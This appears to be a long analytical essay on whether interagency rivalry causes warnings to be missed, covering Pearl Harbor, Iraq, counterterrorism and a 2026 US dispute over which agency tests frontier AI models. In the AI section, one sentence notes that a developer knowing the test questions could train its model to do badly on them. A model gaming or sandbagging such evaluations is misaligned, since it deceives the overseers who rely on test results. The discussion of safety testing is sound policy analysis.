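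The CIA had honest reasons for its position. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than American intelligence had believed, so analysts were afraid of missing a programme a second time. The army's specialists on conventional weapons told the CIA, wrongly, that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets. The Energy Department also weakened its dissent by agreeing, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

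The way the CIA tested the tubes looks least like fair discounting. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the agency had not consulted the Energy Department's experts when it arranged tests of whether the tubes could withstand being spun at high speed. An agency that doubts a rival's competence can test that doubt by letting the rival examine the evidence. This would have taken very little effort, because the CIA had the tubes and the specialists already worked for the government.

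## Whether rivalry is the cause, or noise, law and routine

The CIA arranged its tests of the tubes without consulting the Energy Department's experts. Rivalry may explain this, but analysts who were afraid of missing a second Iraqi bomb programme might have been just as firm in shutting out a colleague in their own agency who disagreed. In most of the cases so far, too, two agencies were competing and a warning had no effect, but the competition may not have been the reason.

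Anyone who blames rivalry for a disaster is making three claims:

1. The warning was specific enough, at the time, for the receiver to act on.
2. It lost weight or never arrived because it came from a rival agency.
3. Acting on it would have prevented the harm or reduced it.

The port manager can contest each of these. He might say that the customs letter was one of hundreds that looked alike. He might show that a law forbade him to move sealed containers, or that he would have filed a memo from his own inspector in the same tray. The port's only crane might also have been broken that week, so the containers would have burned even if he had heeded the letter.

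### Pearl Harbor, signals and noise

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed 2,403 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages in a project called Magic, so the surprise looked hard to excuse.

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of military intelligence, distinguished signals, the pieces of evidence that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. She wrote that the United States had never known so much about an enemy, but missed the attack because the relevant signals lay among too much noise.

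The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, summarises the book's evidence that no person or agency ever held all the signals at once. In Washington, signals about Japan competed with a vast number from the war in Europe. There had already been alerts that year in June, July and October. The few officials who could read Magic saw each message too briefly to study it, and assumed that the others would interpret it as they did. None of the last-minute estimates of Japan's targets included Pearl Harbor.

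After a disaster, investigators know which signals to look for, which makes the danger seem more obvious than it was. If batteries start a fire at a port, for example, a journalist can later search the customs files for battery shipments and find the eleven relevant manifests in an afternoon. Before the fire, those eleven might have been among four hundred that looked odd, mostly because of typing errors, and nobody knew to search for batteries.

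If a customs analyst had already picked out the eleven and written to the port, however, the other 389 would not excuse the manager's failure to act. Noise is a good explanation when nobody wrote a warning, but a poor one when somebody sent a clear warning and it was ignored. Pearl Harbor falls between these cases because the warning was specific about the danger of war but wrong about the place. On 27 November 1941, Washington sent war warnings to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii. According to *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Defense Department review of the two men's treatment by the government, Washington warned them that Japan might attack at any moment but gave the likely targets as the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula, or Borneo.

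Wohlstetter also found rivalry between and within the services. Her most glaring example was between the Navy's war planners and its intelligence staff. Under the same-message test, a quarrel inside the Navy can't show that the boundary between the Army and the Navy was the deciding factor.

The signals before Pearl Harbor may not have been hopelessly buried. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, used Bayesian reasoning to conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. To illustrate how it could with invented figures, suppose the chance of an attack on Hawaii was 2% before the silence, and that carriers fall silent 90% of the time when sailing to attack and 30% of the time otherwise. The silence then raises the chance to about 6%, which is still low but might justify more patrols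 with a whole fleet at stake. However, Blum and Paté-Cornell already knew that the silence mattered when they chose to model it, which weakens their argument.

Noise also can't account for the warnings that leaders received, understood and rejected. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that major failures of warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and not from analysts who overlook the data. He thought such failures were inevitable because the usual remedies are either impractical or create new problems. A devil's advocate, for example, takes up time that leaders don't have, and leaders may learn to ignore one who objects to everything out of duty.

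Betts's argument is a reason to doubt promises that merging agencies, which he considered a mixed blessing, would end intelligence failures. It doesn't show that rivalry is harmless, because rivalry could make failures more frequent even if some would occur under any arrangement. A leader's psychology also includes opinions about whom to trust, so a leader who dismisses a correct estimate may be doing so because it came from a rival. Only the same-message test could distinguish rivalry from other reasons for the dismissal.

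### What the division in Hawaii still explains

In 1941 the Army and the Navy belonged to separate departments, and only the president had authority over both. In Hawaii, the Army's job was to defend the fleet in port, and the Navy had taken over long-range air reconnaissance early that year. Short, the Army commander there, therefore depended on the Navy to tell him that an enemy was coming. His fighters were on four hours' notice, and his anti-aircraft ammunition was some distance from the guns.

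Dorn found that Short apparently never asked whether the Navy was flying the patrols. In the war warning, Washington had ordered Short himself to carry out reconnaissance, but he assumed the order was worded wrongly because he thought the Army's chief of staff knew this was now the Navy's task. His reply described precautions against sabotage but not reconnaissance, and apparently nobody in Washington noticed. Kimmel never asked in detail how Short planned to defend the fleet.

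On 2 December, Kimmel learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, whose radio signals nobody had detected for more than two weeks. He did not tell Short. This is the closest the case comes to a withheld warning. Dorn says that bureaucratic rivalries hampered the sharing of information, but the details he gives suggest tact more than competition. The two men got on well and thought it improper to inquire into each other's professional business, which was apparently normal at the time.

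The news also probably would not have alarmed Short. Kimmel had it and still kept his ships in port at a low level of readiness against air attack. Frank Knox, the Navy secretary, wrote in his *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* that the attack had completely surprised both services. If the Navy had been withholding a clear warning, it should have been less surprised than the Army.

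Short would have gained more from learning that the Navy was leaving most of the ocean unwatched, because he would then have had much less reason to count on several hours' notice of an attack. Kimmel did not have enough aircraft to search the full circle around Hawaii for long, but Dorn points out that he could have searched part of it and used cruisers and destroyers as lookouts. The division between the services helps to explain why each commander relied on a precaution that the other had not taken.

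An Army board of inquiry put more of the blame on the Navy's confusing chain of command. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, one admiral held four positions in Hawaii and another held six, and the board complained that the Army could not tell which of them was responsible. The board also found that the joint defence plan the two services had agreed on was not in operation when Japan attacked. An Army board had an obvious interest in blaming the Navy, but its finding about the plan reflects badly on both services.

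The last chance to raise the alarm was lost within the Army. On the morning of the attack, a private at an Army radar station reported a large formation of planes. The only officer at the information centre, who was there for training, assumed they were American bombers due from the West Coast and in effect told him to forget it, as Time recounts.

Even if Kimmel and Short had shared everything they knew, they probably would not have stopped the Japanese. Dorn concluded that different choices might not have led to the discovery of the carriers or prevented the attack, but could have reduced the damage. During the first wave the Army fired none of its anti-aircraft batteries, and only four of its fighters got into the air.

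### Law and routine in Britain and the United States

If agencies fight over turf out of self-interest, they should do so in every country where they have similar interests. In *Why inter-agency operations break down*, Foley (2016) tested this by comparing counterterrorism in the United States and Britain, using many interviews with security officials in both countries.

Foley thinks that British and American agencies probably have a similar interest in expanding their work. But he found that serious turf battles had been rare in Britain since 2001 and fairly common in the United States. British police officers complained about the other security agencies, but the complaints seldom turned into conflict. Self-interest alone can't explain the American battles, because it was present in both countries.

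His own explanation starts with how each state divides power. In the United States, powerful congressional committees divide tasks such as counterterrorism so that they and the agencies they oversee all have a part. After 2001, intelligence units in the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon moved into domestic work that the FBI was already doing. Britain's government, which faces a weaker parliament, gave each agency a distinct job. MI5 handles domestic intelligence, MI6 handles foreign intelligence, and London's Metropolitan Police leads terrorism investigations nationwide.

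The agencies then developed different routines. In a summary for Good Authority (2016), Foley writes that MI5 desk officers can assign tasks to police officers as well as to their own colleagues. When a case becomes critical, MI5 and the police form a joint group to decide whether to make arrests. American agencies also have formal arrangements but rely heavily on personal contacts, which work well until someone forgets to call or doesn't know whom to call.

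In 2008 and 2009, the FBI investigated e-mails that Nidal Hasan, an Army major, had sent to Anwar al-Awlaki, a known inciter of terrorism. The FBI usually told the Pentagon informally when it investigated a Pentagon employee, but this time it did not contact the department's counterintelligence officials. Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. Foley thinks those officials would probably have investigated him more thoroughly if they had been told. The FBI's failure to tell them is consistent with rivalry, since the Pentagon was encroaching on the FBI's work, but it could also have been unintentional, since the practice was an informal habit and no rule made anyone responsible for it.

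Foley's comparison of Britain and the United States is persuasive evidence that turf wars are not inevitable. It is weaker evidence of what causes them, because the two countries differ in many ways. For example, the United States has many more agencies, so more pairs might quarrel. Foley also had to assume that the agencies' interests were similar, and British officials may be more discreet with an academic interviewer.

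Foley's account also leaves room for rivalry. Agencies compete when the law gives them the same job, and separating their jobs would remove much of what they compete for. In the American cases, then, overlapping mandates may be the underlying cause and may do their damage by creating rivalry. This fits Busuioc's finding that agencies protect their turf when cooperation threatens their unique reputations. A reformer who accepted Foley's account would redraw the mandates and write down who must call whom, and would expect little from appeals to team spirit. Foley doubts that this will happen, since Congress benefits from the overlaps and people rarely question old routines.

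### A test with 4,000 proposals

Interviews and famous disasters can't show how often turf matters in ordinary work. In *Turf wars in government administration*, Finke (2020) studied why departments of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, contribute to each other's policy proposals. He examined all of the roughly 4,000 proposals that the Commission adopted and published between 2015 and 2017.

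Finke contrasted the behavior expected under two possible motives of department heads. If they care about good policy, their departments should cooperate efficiently and contribute where their expertise is useful. If they are competing for turf, their departments should join in whenever a competitor does, and waste effort.

Finke found that departments in the Commission were more likely to contribute to politically prominent proposals if they expected competing departments to do so. They left technical proposals that attracted little political attention to the most specialised departments. Finke concluded that competition for turf is a significant motive for cooperation in the Commission.

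A department might also join in out of concern for good policy, because it expects its competitor to write a one-sided proposal. A prominent proposal may also attract several departments because it affects all of them. Still, turf is a natural explanation for why the pattern appears on prominent proposals and not on technical ones.

The departments Finke studied compete by taking part, whereas the agencies in most warning cases kept quiet or ignored what they were told. Applied to warnings, his result would mean that rivalry matters most once a danger is prominent and several agencies want to be seen dealing with it. A routine letter about shipping manifests would go to whichever office specialises in such things, if there is one. Rivalry is therefore a less likely explanation for why agencies withhold or ignore early warnings, which seldom concern anything prominent.

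### Compulsory sharing after 2001

The American reforms after September 2001 provide a rough test of whether hoarding information was the main problem. If it was, forcing agencies to share should have prevented most later failures, and most of the rest should have involved withheld information.

In 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies, and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to bring together everything they knew about terrorism. It also ordered the government to set up a system for sharing that information. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, describes these reforms and one of the failures that prompted them. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned his headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. Nobody in the FBI's bin Laden unit saw the memo until after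 the attacks. A law requiring the FBI to share with the CIA would not have helped much, because the memo had not reached the right people inside the FBI. It might have helped with Mihdhar's visa, which the CIA kept to itself.

The system's best-known test came on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner flying from Amsterdam to Detroit. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had organised the plot. Abdulmutallab's bomb caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him.

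Five weeks before the flight, Abdulmutallab's father had told officials at the US embassy in Abuja that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and was planning to go to Yemen. The embassy reported this, and its officials recommended putting the son on the No Fly list. Other agencies had fragmentary information about a plot and about a man they had only partly identified. Nobody connected the information, and Abdulmutallab flew on a valid American visa, which the State Department had at first missed because of a misspelling of his name.

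The White House (2010) reviewed the case within weeks and concluded that the old barriers to sharing had "largely been overcome". Analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could have seen all the relevant information, but they had concentrated on threats to Americans in Yemen and had not searched all their databases. No agency took responsibility for following the threat to its end.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) gives a less favorable picture of the reforms. Four of the fourteen points of failure it lists involve reports that did not reach people who might have used them. The CIA did not send out a key report until after the attack. The senators recommended that temporary postings should no longer delay such work, which suggests that the delay had a routine cause. An FBI analyst could not open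 relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because her computer profile was set up incorrectly. The CIA also failed to distribute some reports to all of its own offices, though the committee found no intent to limit access to them.

Officials at CIA headquarters and the NCTC seem to have discounted the embassy's recommendation, possibly because they were applying a rule. They decided that the evidence was too weak to put Abdulmutallab on any watchlist and entered him only in a general database. The senators found that the analysts did not believe the watchlisting standard let them give extra weight to a judgment from the field. If the finding is right, they would have treated the recommendation much the same whichever agency had sent it.

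The case counts against hoarding as a complete explanation, since the attempt nearly succeeded even though most of the information was available. It can't show how much hoarding there was in 2001, or how many plots better sharing stopped between then and the attempt. The White House mentioned many successes, most of them secret. But the Fort Hood shooting, seven weeks before the attempt, involved the kind of gap between agencies that the reforms were supposed to close.

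Two Republican senators, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, rejected the claim that the failures of 2009 were unlike those of 2001. They had taken part in Congress's inquiry into the September 11 attacks, and they again saw poor search tools and no agency that considered itself responsible for tracking every threat. The White House had reason to present its agencies' failure as new, and the senators to defend their earlier diagnosis, but both agreed that nobody had been in charge of following the threat.

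The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also doubted that the barriers were gone. It had put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk problems, and in 2007 it said more needed to be done. A 2011 report that Foley cites still called for a better road map. The office took the subject off the list in 2017. Such audits mostly assess plans and management, so they can't show how many warnings reached someone who could use them.

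More sharing can also add noise. Sims and Gallucci (2010), writing in the Washington Post after the attempted bombing, argued that critical items become harder to find when at least sixteen federal agencies must all share with one another. They proposed letting ambassadors and intelligence station chiefs flag a name directly to airlines when they trusted the source. An airline clerk who knew of a father's worry might then act on it when the son offered to pay cash and had no luggage. This would get a warning to the right person quickly, but it would also let a mistaken or malicious relative keep an innocent person off a plane, which is one reason for having a standard of evidence.

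### The case for having two agencies watch

Some people defend duplication between agencies, if not rivalry itself. In 1969 the American political scientist Martin Landau disputed reformers' usual view that overlapping agencies are wasteful. He pointed out that engineers deliberately put duplicate parts into aircraft, because a machine with back-ups can be more reliable than any of its parts, and he thought governments should sometimes do the same.

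Suppose two offices watch for the same dangers and each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, then out of 100 dangers the first office misses 20 and the second catches 16 of those, so both miss only 4%.

The calculation depends on the offices making different mistakes. If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation between the offices' misses (r) | Dangers that both miss |
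|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

At the bottom of the table, the government is paying for two offices and getting the protection of one.

The White House had expected the "intentional redundancy" of the CIA and the NCTC to provide extra protection in 2009. But analysts at both had weak search tools and were preoccupied with Yemen, so what one agency missed, the other was likely to miss too. Each could also assume that the other was looking. If having a back-up makes each office careless enough to miss 45% of the dangers, together they will miss about 20% even when their mistakes are independent, which is no better than one careful office that misses 20% on its own.

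Duplication also produces more false alarms. If two independent offices each sound an alarm in 10% of harmless cases, at least one will do so in 19% of them, and the port manager will start skimming the letters. But a warning from both would be much stronger evidence than a warning from one. Suppose each office also catches 80% of real dangers, and 5% of suspicious shipments are dangerous. A warning from one office, when the other's view is unknown, raises the chance of danger to about 30%, while independent warnings from both raise it to about 77%.

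Competition could help keep two offices independent, since rivals are less likely to copy each other's conclusions. The Energy Department's specialists were useful on the aluminium tubes because they did not share the CIA's view. If agencies share everything, analysts who read the same drafts may make the same mistakes. One compromise is for agencies to exchange evidence early but wait to share their conclusions.

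None of this helps if the office that sees the danger can't get anyone to act. In their additional views for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Chambliss and Burr welcomed overlapping analysis as a way to catch what others missed, but insisted that one agency must have final responsibility. The NCTC had told the committee that no single agency did. At the port, customs and the safety inspector could both look for dangerous cargo, as long as a written rule named the one person who had to move it.

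## The 2026 dispute over who tests AI models for the US government

For most of 2026 the US government had no settled rule about which agency should test powerful AI models for dangers, or which should act on the results. Several agencies wanted to do the testing. Their dispute resembled the contest for the inspection yard more than the affair of the customs letter, because it was about who would be in a position to give warnings. Much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, some of whom had reason to favor one side.

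### From a test score to a warning

Testers find out what an AI model can do by setting it tasks. To measure its hacking skill, they might give it a practice network with known weaknesses and count how often it breaks in. To find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, they might ask it about the difficult steps and have specialists judge the answers. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* lists hacking and help with biological or nuclear weapons among the dangers the Commerce Department's testing centre looks for.

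Publicly available models usually refuse such requests. NIST, which houses the centre, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* that developers often supply versions with these safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model could do if a thief stole it or a determined user got round its refusals.

Suppose a new model breaks into 30 of 50 practice networks, and its predecessor broke into two. These scores are raw data, like the weights on the shipping manifests. The testers turn them into a warning when they tell hospitals, for example, that a model able to exploit a certain kind of flaw will go on sale in a month, and that the hospitals should fix the flaw before then.

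A test can show what a model can do, but not whether anyone will use it that way. A low score may also reflect the testers' methods more than the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly fixed about 270 bugs with the help of Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and other models. Uren (2026) notes in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that Mozilla stressed how much depended on the software it had built to steer the models. Two agencies could therefore test the same model and disagree in good faith about how dangerous it is.

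### Five bodies with a claim

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its central task is to test what commercial AI models can do, and it is also the industry's main contact in government.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services defend theirs. The Treasury manages the government's finances and is concerned with threats to banks.

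The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created within the White House in 2021, is responsible for coordinating the other agencies. But Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, writes that it has 85 staff and few powers of its own. Its influence depends largely on the president's confidence in the director, who in 2026 was Sean Cairncross.

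A model that is good at hacking concerns all five. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities. By the end of the month the NSA and CAISI had access to it but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA, the agency best placed to warn a power company, therefore could not examine the model for itself. A rival agency may not have been responsible, because the White House was still negotiating access with Anthropic.

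### CAISI's agreements and the missing announcement

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued with updates, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

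Evaluators from other agencies could take part in CAISI's tests and gave feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce to Collaborate on* lists the founding members of November 2024, which included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies belonged. Members were to develop tests and assess the risks together. TRAINS is the best evidence of cooperation among the agencies in the dispute, although a membership list doesn't show how fully or quickly they shared results.

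CAISI took down its announcement of the new agreements three days after publishing it. Its staff were told to remove the page but were given no explanation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to*. Uren relates that The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" in the White House.

Jurisdiction would explain this sensitivity fairly well. The announcement called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, and officials who wanted another agency in charge could easily have read that as a claim to jurisdiction. But the White House was also considering an executive order on testing, and may not have wanted any agency to appear to have settled the policy first. The agreements apparently survived, because opponents of the order soon cited CAISI's work as a reason not to sign it. CAISI therefore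 lost some publicity through the removal, but no warning was stopped.

### The proposal to give testing to the intelligence agencies

Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in The Washington Post that the administration was sharply split over who should evaluate AI models (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). One person described the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides as a "knife fight".

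Cairncross's office had proposed a large testing centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It had also been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. One of Axios' two sources for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said the Pentagon plan was in the works before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, so the wish to give national security agencies more of the work was not simply a reaction to alarm about that model.

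National security officials argued that intelligence agencies should assess models capable of finding and exploiting software flaws on their own. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies, and that other countries would see the tests as part of a weapons programme. The first prediction already looked doubtful, because the NSA was among the few agencies with access to Mythos Preview. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access to* (2026) that the intelligence agencies needed to see the models early, but that Commerce should also have a role.

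The dispute fits the first premise of the concession argument, that authority tends to go to whoever defines the problem. A hacking model belongs with the intelligence agencies if it is mainly a weapon, and with Commerce if it is mainly a commercial product. Neither definition covers everything. Uren points out that AI companies also worry about models helping with biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's specialty, and that no single agency has all the expertise needed.

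Busuioc's study of Europol would also predict Commerce's resistance, because the proposed centre would have duplicated CAISI's work. But Commerce officials could have made the same objections because they sincerely believed that a civilian tester would learn more from the companies.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. The draft would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop. Trump said he was worried about weakening America's lead in AI. Frazier reports that David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had talked him out of signing, and that neither Cairncross nor the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, knew in advance. Rivalry between agencies explains little about the cancellation, since the argument was over how much the government should interfere with AI companies.

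### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says this version aims to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence.

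| Body | Designing the tests and the voluntary programme | Determining what counts as a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Jointly responsible | Its director decides |
| Treasury | Jointly responsible | No stated role |
| CISA | Jointly responsible | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | No stated role |

The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had already tested more models than any new process could have done by then. The official reason for involving so many agencies was that advanced AI raised national security issues requiring "coordinated action". That may well be true, but it does not explain why the department that already had a testing centre got only a right to be consulted. The obvious explanation is rivalry over jurisdiction. A more innocent one is that the order covers only hacking, which the NSA and CISA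 understand better than most agencies.

This narrow scope could itself lead the government to overlook dangers. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing a biological virus would not meet the order's threshold. CAISI also tested for biological dangers and could still detect one, but the new process had no way to pass such a finding to the people who could act on it.

Secrecy may also keep developers from learning what the government has found, whichever way the order is read. The order directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share results. The phrase more naturally refers to the threshold for covered models, which would leave it unclear who decides about sharing. Breaking Defense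 (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that a company could neither see nor contest the benchmark.

Often only a model's developer can change it, so withholding a bad result from the developer could leave the danger in place. But there are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. Detailed results could show criminals what to try, and a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them.

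The order did create a channel for warnings about software flaws. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse would work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find flaws and distribute repairs. If it works, a hospital could get a repair without knowing which agency found the flaw. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in the next financial year. The report also said it was unclear what the agencies' proper roles were in developing the tests.

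### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, Cairncross was one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

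The Journal connected the pause with growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy is a reasonable response to that concern, because a report describing exactly how a model broke into a network might help an attacker. The concern is a less convincing reason to stop all public reports, because CAISI could have published a summary without the dangerous details.

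Cairncross took part in the decision and his office had proposed a competing test centre, so jurisdiction is a plausible motive. Published reports build an agency's reputation, and stopping them would also deprive CAISI of credit. But the facts are also consistent with Cairncross having long believed that such tests should be classified, and wanting to stop publication for that reason. No document released so far shows which consideration mattered more.

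In a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible and work alongside the NSA. He argued that companies used CAISI's findings to avoid unsafe products. CAISI had published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026, and its work had exposed serious security weaknesses in them. Withholding such reports would do little to protect American secrets and could leave businesses without a useful warning.

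The instruction had a smaller effect inside the government. According to the Journal, CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the halt does not show that the NSA or CISA missed anything. It is also not clear that CAISI fared worse than its competitor, the NSA, because the order had made the NSA's test process classified from the start. The same-message test would require a case in which the White House let one agency publish a finding and stopped another from publishing a similar one.

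The White House had not given up on CAISI. When the centre's director, Chris Fall, left in the summer after three months in the post, Johnson wrote that the White House had made its work one of the main ways of identifying models with a big jump in capabilities. This suggests that the dispute had no clear winner, and that some officials valued CAISI's results as long as it kept them private.

### The Treasury and the National Cyber Director

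By mid-June the officials who had gained from the order were quarrelling. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. The White House replied that the two men were working closely together.

Cairncross's reported complaint was purely about jurisdiction, since it concerned who was acting and not whether the danger was real. He had some grounds for it, because Congress had given his office the coordinating job. Bessent's complaint was about speed. Frazier, citing Politico, writes that Bessent feared for the financial system. Mission essence may therefore explain why he noticed this danger early, since a Treasury secretary would worry about criminals breaking into banks even without a theory of AI.

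Source credibility also matters here. At his confirmation hearing, Cairncross had acknowledged that he lacked a technical background in cybersecurity, and several officials and industry figures reportedly doubted that he could lead on such a technical matter. It could therefore have been fair to discount his judgment. But his critics wanted a different policy, which gave them a motive to question his expertise, and Bessent had little or no technical background either.

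During this dispute, one warning seems to have reached an agency that could act on it. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the order apparently followed another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards. If the tip was Amazon's, the warning passed through the Treasury to Commerce, which acted on it despite having just lost influence to the Treasury. This does not show that the order was wise, and it came before the new tests could have begun.

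### The NSA and the models nobody had to submit

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies had joined the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). By September the NSA was helping to implement the classified tests, and Defense One (2026) said the agency had a leading role in the administration's AI policy.

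Kosiba's remark is weak evidence of rivalry. An agency trying to expand its authority would ask for all the models, but so would a careful tester, because nobody can tell which model is dangerous before examining it. The remark would be stronger evidence if the NSA had tried to stop CAISI from seeing the same models, but none of the reports on the dispute describes such an attempt.

The NSA's main task is spying on foreign computer networks, which could affect what it does with a test result. If a model finds a software flaw that may be useful for spying, the NSA would have to choose between warning the software's users and keeping the flaw for its own operations. This is much like the choice Sales imagined over the spy in the nuclear regulator, whom the CIA would use and the FBI would arrest. The NSA's potential conflict is a reason to want a second tester whose job does not include breaking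 into networks, but it is not evidence that the NSA has withheld an AI test result.

Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that in August the White House told major developers the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the same day Cairncross said he wanted American models of this kind to become the world's preferred choice. The exclusion looks more like an effort to promote the industry than the result of a fight between agencies. It also leaves these models untested by the programme, even though a developer cannot take back a downloaded model if a later test shows that it is dangerous. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's open-weight models before and could perhaps test these too, but since June it had been unable to publish its findings.

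### The October task force without CISA

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Its leaders would be director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) says the group would deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Trump said it would coordinate the government's dealings with them.

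The announcement left out CISA, although working with infrastructure operators is CISA's central task. The next day, Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen". It was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously*, experts told Geller (2026) that the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA.

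Choosing Clayton gave the intelligence agencies' chief the kind of leading role that Cairncross's office had sought for those agencies in May, so jurisdiction may have mattered. But CISA's weakness is at least as good an explanation. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, and the agency had had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, according to the Brennan Center. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy for President Obama, said in May that CISA lacked the "bench strength" to take part in planning the response to AI. If he was right, officials may have passed over CISA because they doubted it could contribute much.

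CISA kept its formal duties under the June order, which included helping to design the tests and giving infrastructure operators access to better tools. An agency can also do useful work without appearing in a presidential announcement. To show that CISA's absence prevented someone from getting a warning, an investigator would need a particular test result, such as a model's successful attack on software that water companies use. They would also need to know when the testers had the result, whether they sent it to CISA or the companies, and whether it arrived in time for a repair. No published account of the dispute identifies such a case.

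### CAISSI and the White House

That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new name was not a sign of disfavour.

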